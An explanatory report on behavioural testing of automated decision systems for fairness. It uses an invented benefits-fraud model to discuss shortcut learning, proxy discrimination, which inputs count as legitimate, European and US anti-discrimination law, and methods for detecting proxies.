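# Behavioural testing of AI decision systems: checking that a model decides for the right reasons across populations and regions

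## What it means for a model to decide for the right reasons

Behavioural testing means judging an AI decision system by its inputs and outputs alone. Testers give the system cases, change facts in those cases, and record how its decisions change. They also compare the results for different groups and places. They need no access to the code or to the numbers inside the model. The method comes from software engineering, where it is also called black-box testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to models that process language.

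The AI systems in this report make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether to investigate a benefit claim, approve a loan or interview a job applicant. Such a system can be right most of the time and still depend on something it should not, such as where a person lives. Here, a model's "reasons" are the facts that its decisions depend on, just as a thermostat's reason for switching on the heating is the temperature of the room. The word does not imply that the model thinks or could explain itself.

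### The claims model

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a claims model to pick out claims for investigation. The model has five inputs, or features: the amount claimed, any mismatch with the claimant's tax records, the age of the claimant's bank account, the bank branch and the postcode. It uses these to compute a score that rises with the estimated chance of fraud. The agency chooses a threshold and flags every claim that scores above it, which means sending the claim to an investigator. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also puts more honest people under investigation.

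The agency built the model from past claims, each with a recorded label of "fraud" or "no fraud". Training adjusted the model until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible. The agency kept some labelled claims out of training and ran the finished model on them. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. The table gives the results for 10,000 held-out claims from two regions, assuming that the labels are true, which is a large assumption in real fraud work.

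| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Flagged claims | 180 | 360 | 540 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Flagged but honest | 108 | 288 | 396 |
| Fraudulent but not flagged | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Honest and not flagged | 5,772 | 3,632 | 9,404 |

The model correctly flags 144 fraudulent claims and correctly leaves 9,404 honest ones unflagged, so it is right on 9,548 of 10,000 claims, an accuracy of 95.5%. A rule that flagged nothing would miss all 200 frauds but score 98%, because it would be right on all 9,800 honest claims. When fraud is this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many honest claims are left unflagged.

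RisCanvi is a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked it against 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. RisCanvi was right 71.5% of the time, about the same as predicting that nobody reoffends, and it missed 84.3% of the people who reoffended. A simple points-based model that the researchers trained on better data was less accurate, at 64.6%, but missed only 17%. It also wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend, against 5.2% for RisCanvi, so which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

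Counting the two kinds of mistake separately fixes the problem with rare cases, but it does not show whether the model relies on postcode. The claims model flags 3% of claims in the North and 9% in the South, although 2% of claims are fraudulent in both. The model may add to the score of anyone with a South postcode. Or it may ignore postcode and flag many honest claimants in the South because a large employer there files its payroll late, which creates a mismatch with their tax records. Either explanation could account for every number in the table.

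### How a model comes to use a shortcut

Training rewards a model only for agreeing with the labels. If postcode helps predict them, training will tend to give it weight, whatever the agency intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a shortcut when it does well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change.

In a toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based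 on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on pictures of the same kind could not show which rule the network had learned, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the rule that people wanted.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case similar to the postcode problem. A model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A fraud model that combined a postcode with the area's past fraud rate would be doing the same.

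A recent formal definition makes the idea exact. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits a model's input *z* into a core part and a spurious part, with *y* as the thing to predict. Two conditions hold:

- in training, *z*(spurious) and *y* are dependent given *z*(core);
- in deployment, *z*(spurious) and *y* are independent given *z*(core).

The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part supplies, but only during training. In shortcut learning, the model relies on it anyway. Suppose a gang filed false claims from a few streets during the years covered by the agency's data, and the police have since broken it up. Postcode improved predictions for those years but no longer does. Held-out claims from the same years would not reveal the problem, because they include the gang's claims too.

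This definition covers only part of what an agency should worry about. Under it, an input is spurious when it stops predicting. A postcode might keep predicting fraud for decades, and it might still be wrong for the agency to use it.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models rely on shortcut features across many benchmarks, that these features can include gender or race, and that a model with high average accuracy can still produce unacceptable results for some subgroups. More data does not necessarily fix this, because even very large datasets contain systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

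An easy way to check a dataset for shortcuts is to try to predict its labels from metadata alone, as *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) did in its audit of a widely used collection of fake news. The agency could do the equivalent by training a model on postcode alone. A good score would show that the shortcut was available, but not that the claims model had used it.

### Equal scores, different inputs

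A training pipeline can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, so even a good held-out score does not single out one sensible model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls such a pipeline underspecified. It identifies underspecification as a key reason why models behave badly after release, and observes that developers often treat these models as interchangeable.

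Models that are about equally accurate can still give different answers in individual cases. Many researchers now call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy within a pool had a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the photographs, at least two models of near-equal accuracy gave different answers.

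Apicella and colleagues then compared which inputs mattered most to pairs of models that gave the same answer. They ranked the inputs using feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's score among its inputs. The rankings often differed, most of all on tabular data when the starting weights varied. They warn that different attributions do not prove different mechanisms. Their tabular data were spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, which are very different from benefit claims.

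Singh and Castillo collected 78 points-based models that score prison inmates' risk, all with near-equal accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about an inmate 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of inmates. The disagreements were mostly about people near the threshold. But the points given to each input varied widely between models. Models can therefore agree about most inmates while using different rules, and they would respond differently when someone's circumstances change. If an inmate gains a qualification, for example, the risk score might drop under one model and barely change under another.

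Which inputs a model relies on can depend on the kind of model as well as on chance in training. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared near-optimal models from several families with near-optimal decision trees alone. It found that the choice of family could change which inputs the models relied on most in every dataset it considered.

*Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) gives a small example of why ordinary test data cannot show whether a model decides for the right reasons. Three models make nearly identical predictions on the available data but differ in how much age or income influences the result. Because age and income are correlated, testing on typical people does not distinguish the models. The tester has to construct atypical people, holding age fixed while income varies. For the claims model, this means writing claims that the agency may never have received, such as two that differ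 only in postcode.

### What testing from outside adds

Constructing cases like these is the core of behavioural testing. Some of the changes should alter the decision and others should not. Since the tester uses only the model's inputs and outputs, the same cases work on models that work quite differently inside, and on a supplier's product that the buyer cannot inspect.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how accuracy scores can hide a model's faults. They tested two language models trained to judge whether two questions ask the same thing, which had scored 91.1% and 91.3% on the standard data. The researchers wrote pairs in which one question asked about a person's life before taking up a job and the other about life after it. One model wrongly judged every pair to be duplicates, while the other made no mistakes. In a separate trial, the team responsible for a commercial model that detects the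 mood of a text used the researchers' method to find new faults in that model, even though the team had already tested it extensively.

### Presence, influence and unequal results

Arguments about whether a model "uses" postcode often run together three questions, and each needs different evidence.

Postcode is one of the claims model's inputs, but that does little to show whether the model's decisions depend on where claimants live. A model can receive an input and give it no weight. It can also get the same information from a proxy, an input that stands in for another fact. If the agency deleted the postcode, the bank branch would still give a good idea of where most claimants live. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) stresses that such indirect influence matters especially in fairness audits, because race and gender are typically not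 explicit inputs.

Whether postcode changes decisions is a question about influence. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) sets out a definition that it takes from Datta and colleagues. Write *m* for the model, *p* and *p′* for two values of the input under test, and *x* for the values of all the others. The input has influence if there is some choice of these values for which

*m*(*x*₁, …, *p*, …, *x*ₙ) ≠ *m*(*x*₁, …, *p′*, …, *x*ₙ).

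Postcode has influence if changing it, with every other input held fixed, would change the outcome of at least one possible claim. A postcode that affects only one unusual claim in ten million meets this definition, so testers also want to know how often decisions change, and for whom. The definition also isolates the direct effect of a single input. When the bank branch is held fixed, the comparison excludes whatever the branch reveals about location.

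When a model has a random element, the tester must choose whether to hold the random draw fixed or compare the probabilities of each outcome. These methods can give different results. For example, a model might toss a fair coin for each claim, flagging South claims on heads and North claims on tails. With the toss held fixed, changing the postcode from South to North always changes the decision, even though every claim has a 50% chance of being flagged.

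The table shows that results differ by region. Claimants in the South are three times as likely to be flagged, and honest claimants there receive more of the mistaken flags. This gap doesn't prove that postcode influences the model's scores, because the late payroll would produce the same gap in a model that ignored postcode. Postcode could also influence scores without creating a regional gap. A model could raise the scores of some South postcodes and lower those of others, leaving the regional totals equal even though individual claimants gained or lost because of their address.

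Even firm proof that an input influences a model's decisions does not show whether that influence is a fault. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter, and they leave the analyst to decide what should not matter for each use. For example, an address on a street that stayed dry is a good reason to query a claim for flood relief but a poor reason to suspect someone of hiding income.

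## Writing down which reasons are legitimate

Statistical measures of fairness rest on the same kind of judgement. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list twenty such measures. One of them, conditional statistical parity, holds when

P(flag | ℓ(*x*), group) = P(flag | ℓ(*x*)),

where *x* stands for all the facts about a case and ℓ(*x*) for the ones that somebody considers legitimate. People who match on the legitimate facts should face the same chance of a flag, whichever group they belong to. The formula gives no help in choosing ℓ. The claims model flags South claimants three times as often as North claimants. If the agency counts a mismatch with tax records as legitimate, it compares claimants with similar mismatches, and the gap may vanish. If the agency rejects the mismatch as a reason, the gap remains.

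### Floods and loans

Whether a feature is a legitimate reason for a decision has to be judged separately for each use. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) point out in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that an insurer covering homes against flooding learns a lot from a postcode, including the terrain and flood history. On a university application, the same postcode has no bearing on merit and is probably a proxy for race or social class.

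The lending example comes from a case before Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same gender, first language, age group and place of residence. The bank did not ask about his income, and it would have given him the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal found that the bank had no evidence that general data about an area proved anything about an individual resident's ability to repay. It prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine to enforce the order.

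A flood reaches every house on a low-lying street, so the street's flood history is evidence about each house, but neighbours do not share debts in that way. Still, the tribunal objected to the use of residence partly because evidence was missing, and a bank with better data might have answered that objection. Whether the bank should then be allowed to use postcode depends on which standard of legitimacy one applies.

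### Prediction, cause and control

Predictive power is the easiest standard to check. The agency trains the model with and without postcode and compares the results on held-out claims. Fraud is equally common in the two regions, so region alone doesn't help predict it. Individual postcodes might still help if fraud clusters on particular streets.

Too many features meet this standard. Sargeant and Magnusson mention hair length, which tracks gender in many cultures, and a lender that turns down applicants who use Android phones. Either feature could improve a model's predictions when the lender lacks better information. They therefore propose a stricter rule, under which a feature is legitimate only if it would still improve the predictions of a modeller who already had the true facts behind the outcome. Hair length fails because it would add nothing once the lender knew an applicant's income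 and debts.

Taken literally, though, this rule would also exclude postcode from flood insurance, since exact measurements of height and drainage would make it redundant. Sargeant and Magnusson allow it there as a legitimate proxy for those facts. It is therefore more useful to ask which missing facts an input stands in for, and whether those facts would be a good reason for the decision. The flood insurer can name them, but the benefits agency would struggle to name a fact about hidden income that a postcode supplies.

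A workable causal standard accepts a feature as a reason if there is a plausible mechanism by which it leads to fraud or fraud leads to it. A rule that admitted only causes would exclude the agency's best evidence, a mismatch with tax records. Fraud produces that mismatch when a claimant leaves out wages that an employer reported. Postcode is harder to justify, because living in the South does not make anyone hide income. The agency would need something like the gang that filed false claims from a few streets, and even then a list of the gang's bank accounts would be better evidence than the addresses of everyone who lived nearby.

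One moral test of a reason is whether it concerns something the person controls. Some philosophers, known as luck egalitarians, hold that people should answer for their choices but should not be disadvantaged by circumstances they did not choose. Postcode is hard to classify under this test because people choose where to live, but only among places they can afford, and people who claim benefits have less choice than most. Even when it is clear whether someone controls a characteristic, that is not enough to decide whether using it is legitimate. Claimants choose their bank branch freely, but the branch is still a poor reason to investigate them. Few people object when a flood insurer takes a nearby river into account, although the homeowner has no control over it.

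### What the public thinks is fair

An agency could also ask people which reasons they consider fair. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States. Of these, 196 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the census on gender, education and political leaning. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information. All ten came from the questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of crime.

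They also rated each kind of information on eight properties:

- whether one can assess it reliably;
- whether it is relevant to the decision;
- whether it is private;
- whether the person can change it by choice;
- whether it can cause the outcome;
- whether using it can create a vicious cycle;
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups;
- whether belonging to such a group can cause it.

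Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges. The item closest to postcode was the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood, with the sample question "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" Using this item seemed unfair to 64% of workers and fair to 30%. Most workers rejected five of the ten kinds of information, although none of the ten recorded race or gender.

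Relevance mattered most. Each extra point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, compared with 1.18 for each point on the choice scale. A simple statistical model predicted participants' verdicts from their eight ratings with 87% to 88% accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts, especially what causes what.

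This gives limited support for keeping postcode out of the claims model, since most people would probably see little connection between an address and honesty about income. Nearly a third of the workers accepted neighbourhood safety, however, and the survey concerned bail, where the stakes are different. More seriously, the two properties concerned with protected groups had no statistically significant effect on the verdicts. Participants also agreed least about those two, which both scored below 0.2 for every kind of information on an index from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). A public survey may therefore exclude inputs that look irrelevant but still admit a relevant-looking one that is a proxy for ethnicity.

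A wider review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), reports the same preference for information directly related to the decision. It also reports that people consider race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health.

### Legal justification in Europe

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, or because of something that corresponds exactly to that trait, as pregnancy does to sex. Indirect discrimination arises when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

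*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines a student grant system that counted living near one's parents as a risk. It illustrates indirect discrimination with a Spanish pension rule that treated part-time workers differently. The EU's Court of Justice found that the rule indirectly discriminated because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women.

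Suppose members of an ethnic minority live mainly in the South, and postcode raises the scores of claimants there. Protecting public money is a legitimate aim. To show that postcode is an appropriate means, the agency needs evidence that it helps to find fraud, and the equal fraud rates in the two regions are evidence against this. To show that postcode is necessary, the agency has to consider alternatives, such as a model retrained without postcode. It can choose a threshold that again produces 540 flags and count how many of the 200 frauds the new model catches. If it catches about as many as the old model's 144, the agency will find it hard to defend postcode as necessary.

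An input can be illegitimate even if it predicts the outcome well. Until 2012 insurers in the EU could use sex to set prices on the basis of actuarial data, but the Court of Justice ended the practice. Sargeant and Magnusson add that under English law good motives are no defence to direct discrimination, although there are statutory exceptions, such as one that lets financial firms price risk by age.

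The law also leaves gaps. Poverty is not a protected characteristic in the United Kingdom, so the lender that rejects Android users would break no equality law. An equality claim may fail if a postcode stands in for poverty alone, where it would succeed if the postcode stood in for ethnicity. The person refused a loan has much the same grievance in both cases, which may be a good reason for an agency to use its freedom to bar inputs that the law permits.

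The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but an amendment in force since July 2026 has delayed many of them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This matters to testers, who often cannot compare ethnic groups because they hold no data on ethnicity.

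The version of the Act adopted in 2024 lists credit scoring as high-risk, with an exemption for systems that detect financial fraud. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and it has no such exemption. A benefits agency might argue that its model only selects claims for a human investigator and so does not assess eligibility, but it could not simply rely on the fraud exemption in the credit entry. Equality law applies to the agency whether or not its model counts as high-risk.

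### Disparate impact in the United States

The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, if it disadvantages a protected group more than others and the organisation cannot justify it. In credit, the doctrine was called the "effects test" and was part of Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

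The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed that test. Its revised rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

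The change is part of a wider policy. *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections regulation B*, a critical commentary from the National Consumer Law Center, dates the effects test to 1977 and links its removal to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to drop disparate impact. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Disparate impact is more secure in employment law, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 and an agency cannot repeal a statute.

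The courts have yet to decide whether the CFPB acted lawfully. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments are scheduled to run to 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. A second lawsuit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

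Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in federal court. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders to consider race in their decisions and that federal law forbids this (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Fourteen state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

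A rule that depends on intent suits models badly, because a model has no intentions and its developers may never have considered the group it disadvantages. The industry's worry about race-conscious decisions is still serious. As of December 2026, a gap between racial groups is no longer enough on its own to trigger Regulation B. But it may still matter under state law, and a court could restore the federal test, so lenders have practical reasons to keep measuring such gaps.

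### Resolving variables and proxies

The standards so far apply to one input at a time, but a difference between groups often affects a decision through several routes, some of them acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, provide terms for describing these routes. They draw a causal graph from a protected trait *A* to the decision *R*, with arrows running from causes to their effects.

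A resolving variable is one that *A* influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from *A* to *R* without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is also a variable that *A* influences, but the analyst has judged that it should not affect the decision.

Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Anyone who treats choice of department as a resolving variable will accept the overall gap, but someone who thinks that the university or society steered women away from certain departments may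 not accept it.

In the claims model, suppose that many members of the minority work for the South employer that files its payroll late. One path then runs from ethnicity through employer and tax mismatch to the flag, and another runs through postcode. The agency might treat the mismatch as resolving and postcode as a proxy, but have the age of the bank account on neither list. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two views that differ on such inputs. On the sceptical view, every path from the trait is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The sceptical view suits a fraud model better, because investigations burden honest people and the agency ought to have a reason for each input that can trigger one.

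Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot, in general, show whether there is unresolved discrimination. Two causal graphs can produce identical statistics for traits, inputs, outcomes and predictions even when only one of them contains unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), accordingly describes labelling variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

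Once the analyst has named a proxy *P*, the requirement is exact. The decision is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values *p* and *p′*,

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*)),

where "do" means setting the value from outside, as an experimenter would, and letting everything that depends on it change too. This can have a surprising consequence. Let *P* be a number that represents postcode and *X* a number that represents bank branch. People tend to use a branch near home, so let *X* = *bA* + *cP* + noise, and let the model's score be *R* = *uP* + *vX*. Setting *P* to *p* gives

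*R* = (*u* + *vc*)*p* + *v*(*bA* + noise).

If *c* is 0.5 and *v* is 4, deleting postcode from the model sets *u* to zero but leaves 2*p* in the score, because the branch still carries information about postcode. To cancel it, the model would have to receive postcode and give it a weight of −2. A tester who then changed the postcode and held the branch fixed would see the score change, and might report a fault in a model that satisfies the definition. Dropping both inputs avoids this problem but also loses any legitimate information the branch contained.

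### Whether anyone can switch race or sex

Many tests are meant to show what the model would have decided if the same person had been of another race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this question is confused. In a causal graph, sex is a separate item that causes other things, such as choice of department. Using the graph also requires assuming modularity, which means that one can change any link without changing the others.

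Hu and Kohler-Hausmann introduce the problem through religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic. If every Catholic began attending Saturday services at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Nobody could sensibly measure the effect of Catholicism while holding all of its beliefs and practices fixed. They say that such features constitute the category, as hydrogen and oxygen constitute water.

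They see sex and race as similar. They compare sex with having attached earlobes. A university that rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, perhaps cruelly, but sex discrimination is a different wrong because sex, unlike earlobe shape, carries social expectations, including expectations about who studies mathematics. If those expectations are part of what sex is as a social category, an analyst who holds choice of department fixed has removed part of what they are studying.

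Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, answers that we can reason about an intervention that nobody can carry out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that their objection was never about practical difficulty. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, whose properties reveal little about water. They accept that one could tell an admissions officer that a candidate is a Catholic who never goes to Mass, and observe the decision, but they deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism.

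Kilbertus and colleagues agree that interventions on race or gender are hard even to conceive, and propose intervening on proxies instead, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home. This is more practical, because a tester can change the name on a form. But the analyst must still choose the proxies, and a model that ignores names may respond to a proxy the analyst left out.

The objection only partly undermines testing, because a tester changes a field in a record, not the person. The tester can establish whether the score moves when "female" becomes "male" on an application without settling what sex is. If the score moves, the model is using the field. But a pass does not rule out that the model acts on sex. A model may ignore the field and still penalise career breaks, and on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account that could be a way of acting on sex itself. They do not claim that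 every such case is wrongful, since a moral theory has to settle that. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) treats their alternative, diagrams of what makes up a social category, as one proposed solution. Such a diagram could help an agency decide which inputs to worry about, but the agency would still have to make that decision.

### A specification for the claims model

Before anyone runs a test, the agency can now write down its judgements about which factors should affect a decision. Each judgement needs a reason that an outsider could dispute and the name of the office responsible for it. Each judgement also leads to a test. An invariance test changes a factor that should not matter and checks that the decision stays the same, while a directional test changes one that should matter and checks that the decision moves in the right direction.

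| Input | Status | Reason | Decided by | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | Allowed | Overstating the amount is a common form of benefit fraud | Head of investigations | Directional: raise the amount alone; the score should not fall |
| Mismatch with tax records | Allowed, to find undeclared income | Wages missing from a claim are direct evidence; an employer's late filing is not the claimant's doing | Head of investigations, with the legal department | Directional: add undeclared wages; the score should rise. Invariance: add a mismatch due only to late filing |
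| Age of bank account | Allowed, to find accounts opened for a false claim | A very new account can be a warning sign, but young people and recent migrants have them too | Policy director, with the equality officer | Directional: make an old account a week old; the score should not fall. Invariance: change two years to ten |
| Bank branch | Barred | The only link to fraud that anyone could name was where the claimant lives | Agency board | Invariance: change the branch alone, then together with the postcode |
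| Postcode | Barred | It supplies no known fact about hidden income and may stand in for ethnicity or poverty | Agency board, on legal advice | Invariance: change the postcode alone, then together with the branch |

"Barred" means that the score must not depend on the input. The agency should still keep postcodes in its records, because it needs them to compare the two regions. The entry applies only to this use of the model, so the board could still allow postcode for flood relief.

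The second row shows a fault before testing begins. The model receives a single figure for the mismatch, so it cannot distinguish hidden wages from a late payroll. It will fail the invariance test wherever the mismatch is enough to push a claim over the threshold. Retraining on the same five inputs will not fix this. The agency has to either wait for the employer's filing before scoring the claim or add an input that records whether the payroll was late.

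## Finding inputs that stand in for a group or a place

The agency has barred postcode and bank branch, but the three inputs it still allows may reveal where claimants live or which ethnic group they belong to. For the same reason, deleting a protected trait from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee that a model stops depending on it. Names on CVs can reveal an applicant's gender, for example, and so can browsing history, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out. A tester therefore needs to know which inputs could act as proxies before changing any of them.

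### Searching for proxies

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) uses "simple proxy" for a single input linked to a protected trait and "complex proxy" for a set of inputs that together are linked to it. Lenders look for variables that correlate strongly with a protected trait, and often keep green, yellow and red lists of them. A list that rates variables one by one can catch only simple proxies.

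To find these, the tester takes each input in turn and checks how the share of claimants from the minority changes with its value. Comparing inputs of different kinds, such as an amount and a postcode, requires a common scale. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use normalised mutual information:

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [H(*X* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *X*)] / H(*X*, *Z*).

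Here *X* is the input and *Z* the trait. H(*Z* | *X*) is the uncertainty about the trait that remains once the input is known, H(*X* | *Z*) is the reverse, and H(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. Values in between can be small even when the input predicts the trait well. For example, if half of all claimants belong to a group, half have a certain feature, and the feature correctly indicates membership for 80% of claimants, the score is only 0.16.

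Inputs that look harmless individually can identify a group in combination. Suppose 4,000 claims from the South divide equally among the four cells below, which show the share of claimants who belong to an ethnic minority. The minority's long-settled families make large claims and have old bank accounts, while its recent arrivals are mostly single people with small claims and new accounts.

| | Large claim | Small claim |
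|---|---|---|
| Old account | 80% | 20% |
| New account | 20% | 80% |

Half of the claimants with old accounts belong to the minority, and so do half of those with new accounts. The same is true of large and small claims, so each input on its own scores 0. Yet a rule that classed large claims from old accounts and small claims from new ones as minority claims would be right 80% of the time.

To find such combinations, the tester trains a second model to predict the trait from all the inputs together, and checks it on claims kept out of training. The second model must be able to combine inputs, as a decision tree does by sorting cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A model that only added up points for each input would miss the pattern in the table. Plain accuracy is a poor measure when the minority is small, for the same reason as with rare fraud. A better measure is how often the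 second model gives a randomly drawn member a higher score than a randomly drawn non-member, counting ties as half. Guessing achieves 50%, and the second model in the example above would achieve 80%.

The agency can run the same search for inputs that stand in for region without any sensitive data, because it knows which region each claim came from. A second model that predicts region from the amount, the tax mismatch and the age of the account would probably do better than chance, since the late payroll gives many people in the South a mismatch. The mismatch is then a proxy for region, although the agency has good reason to use it to find undeclared income.

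According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, dropping an input that stands in for a group or a place makes the model less accurate, and keeping it carries some regulatory risk. But a second model's success at predicting the trait from the inputs is weak evidence of a fault. As Datta and colleagues observe, almost any trait becomes predictable with enough inputs, and banning every input that contributes to the prediction would rule out most machine learning.

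### When a model uses a proxy

An input can be associated with a protected trait without affecting any decision. Datta and colleagues therefore use the term "proxy use" only when an intermediate quantity computed by the model is strongly associated with the trait and also influences the result.

They illustrate this with banks that serve four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly black. A bank that lends only in the two white areas is using postcode as a proxy for race. A bank that lends in one white area and one black area also relies on postcode, but whether an applicant lives in one of those two areas is unrelated to race. Comparing approval rates by race would distinguish the two banks. It would miss a third bank that sorts applicants by postcode as the first does, but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The third bank's offers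 no longer correlate with race, although race still helps to determine who gets them.

The full postcode predicts race equally well at all of these banks, so the association that matters is between race and the part of the postcode the bank uses. The formula therefore counts uncertainty in both directions. The full postcode may predict race, but it scores lower because race does not predict the exact postcode. A variable that records only whether an address lies in a white area scores much higher.

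To measure influence, Datta and colleagues draw two people at random, replace the quantity computed for the first with the one computed for the second, and see whether the decision changes. With *q* for the quantity, *m* for the rest of the model, and *x* and *x′* for the two people, the influence is

ι = P( *m*(*x*, *q*(*x*)) ≠ *m*(*x*, *q*(*x′*)) ).

A tester without access to the model's internals can do the same with whole inputs. For the claims model, the tester copies the amount and account age from one claim into another, submits the altered claim and records whether the flag changes. The results need careful interpretation because flags are rare. Even if one input alone determined every flag, swapping it would change the decision only about 10% of the time (2 × 0.054 × 0.946), because in most pairs neither claim is flagged.

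Datta and colleagues tested their method on census records of roughly 48,000 people, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree. The tree first split on relationship status, which usually reveals gender in these data because its values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair program looked for parts of the tree that exceeded set limits on both association and influence, and replaced pieces of the tree with constants. It kept the relationship split but replaced a later split on education, which greatly reduced the influence of the first split.

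In a second dataset, of 125 Japanese credit applications, the tree first split applicants by whether they had a job. Having a job had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the tree's final decisions. A lender could plausibly defend this split as necessary for judging who can repay. Datta and colleagues count proxy use as proxy discrimination only when someone responsible judges that particular use unacceptable.

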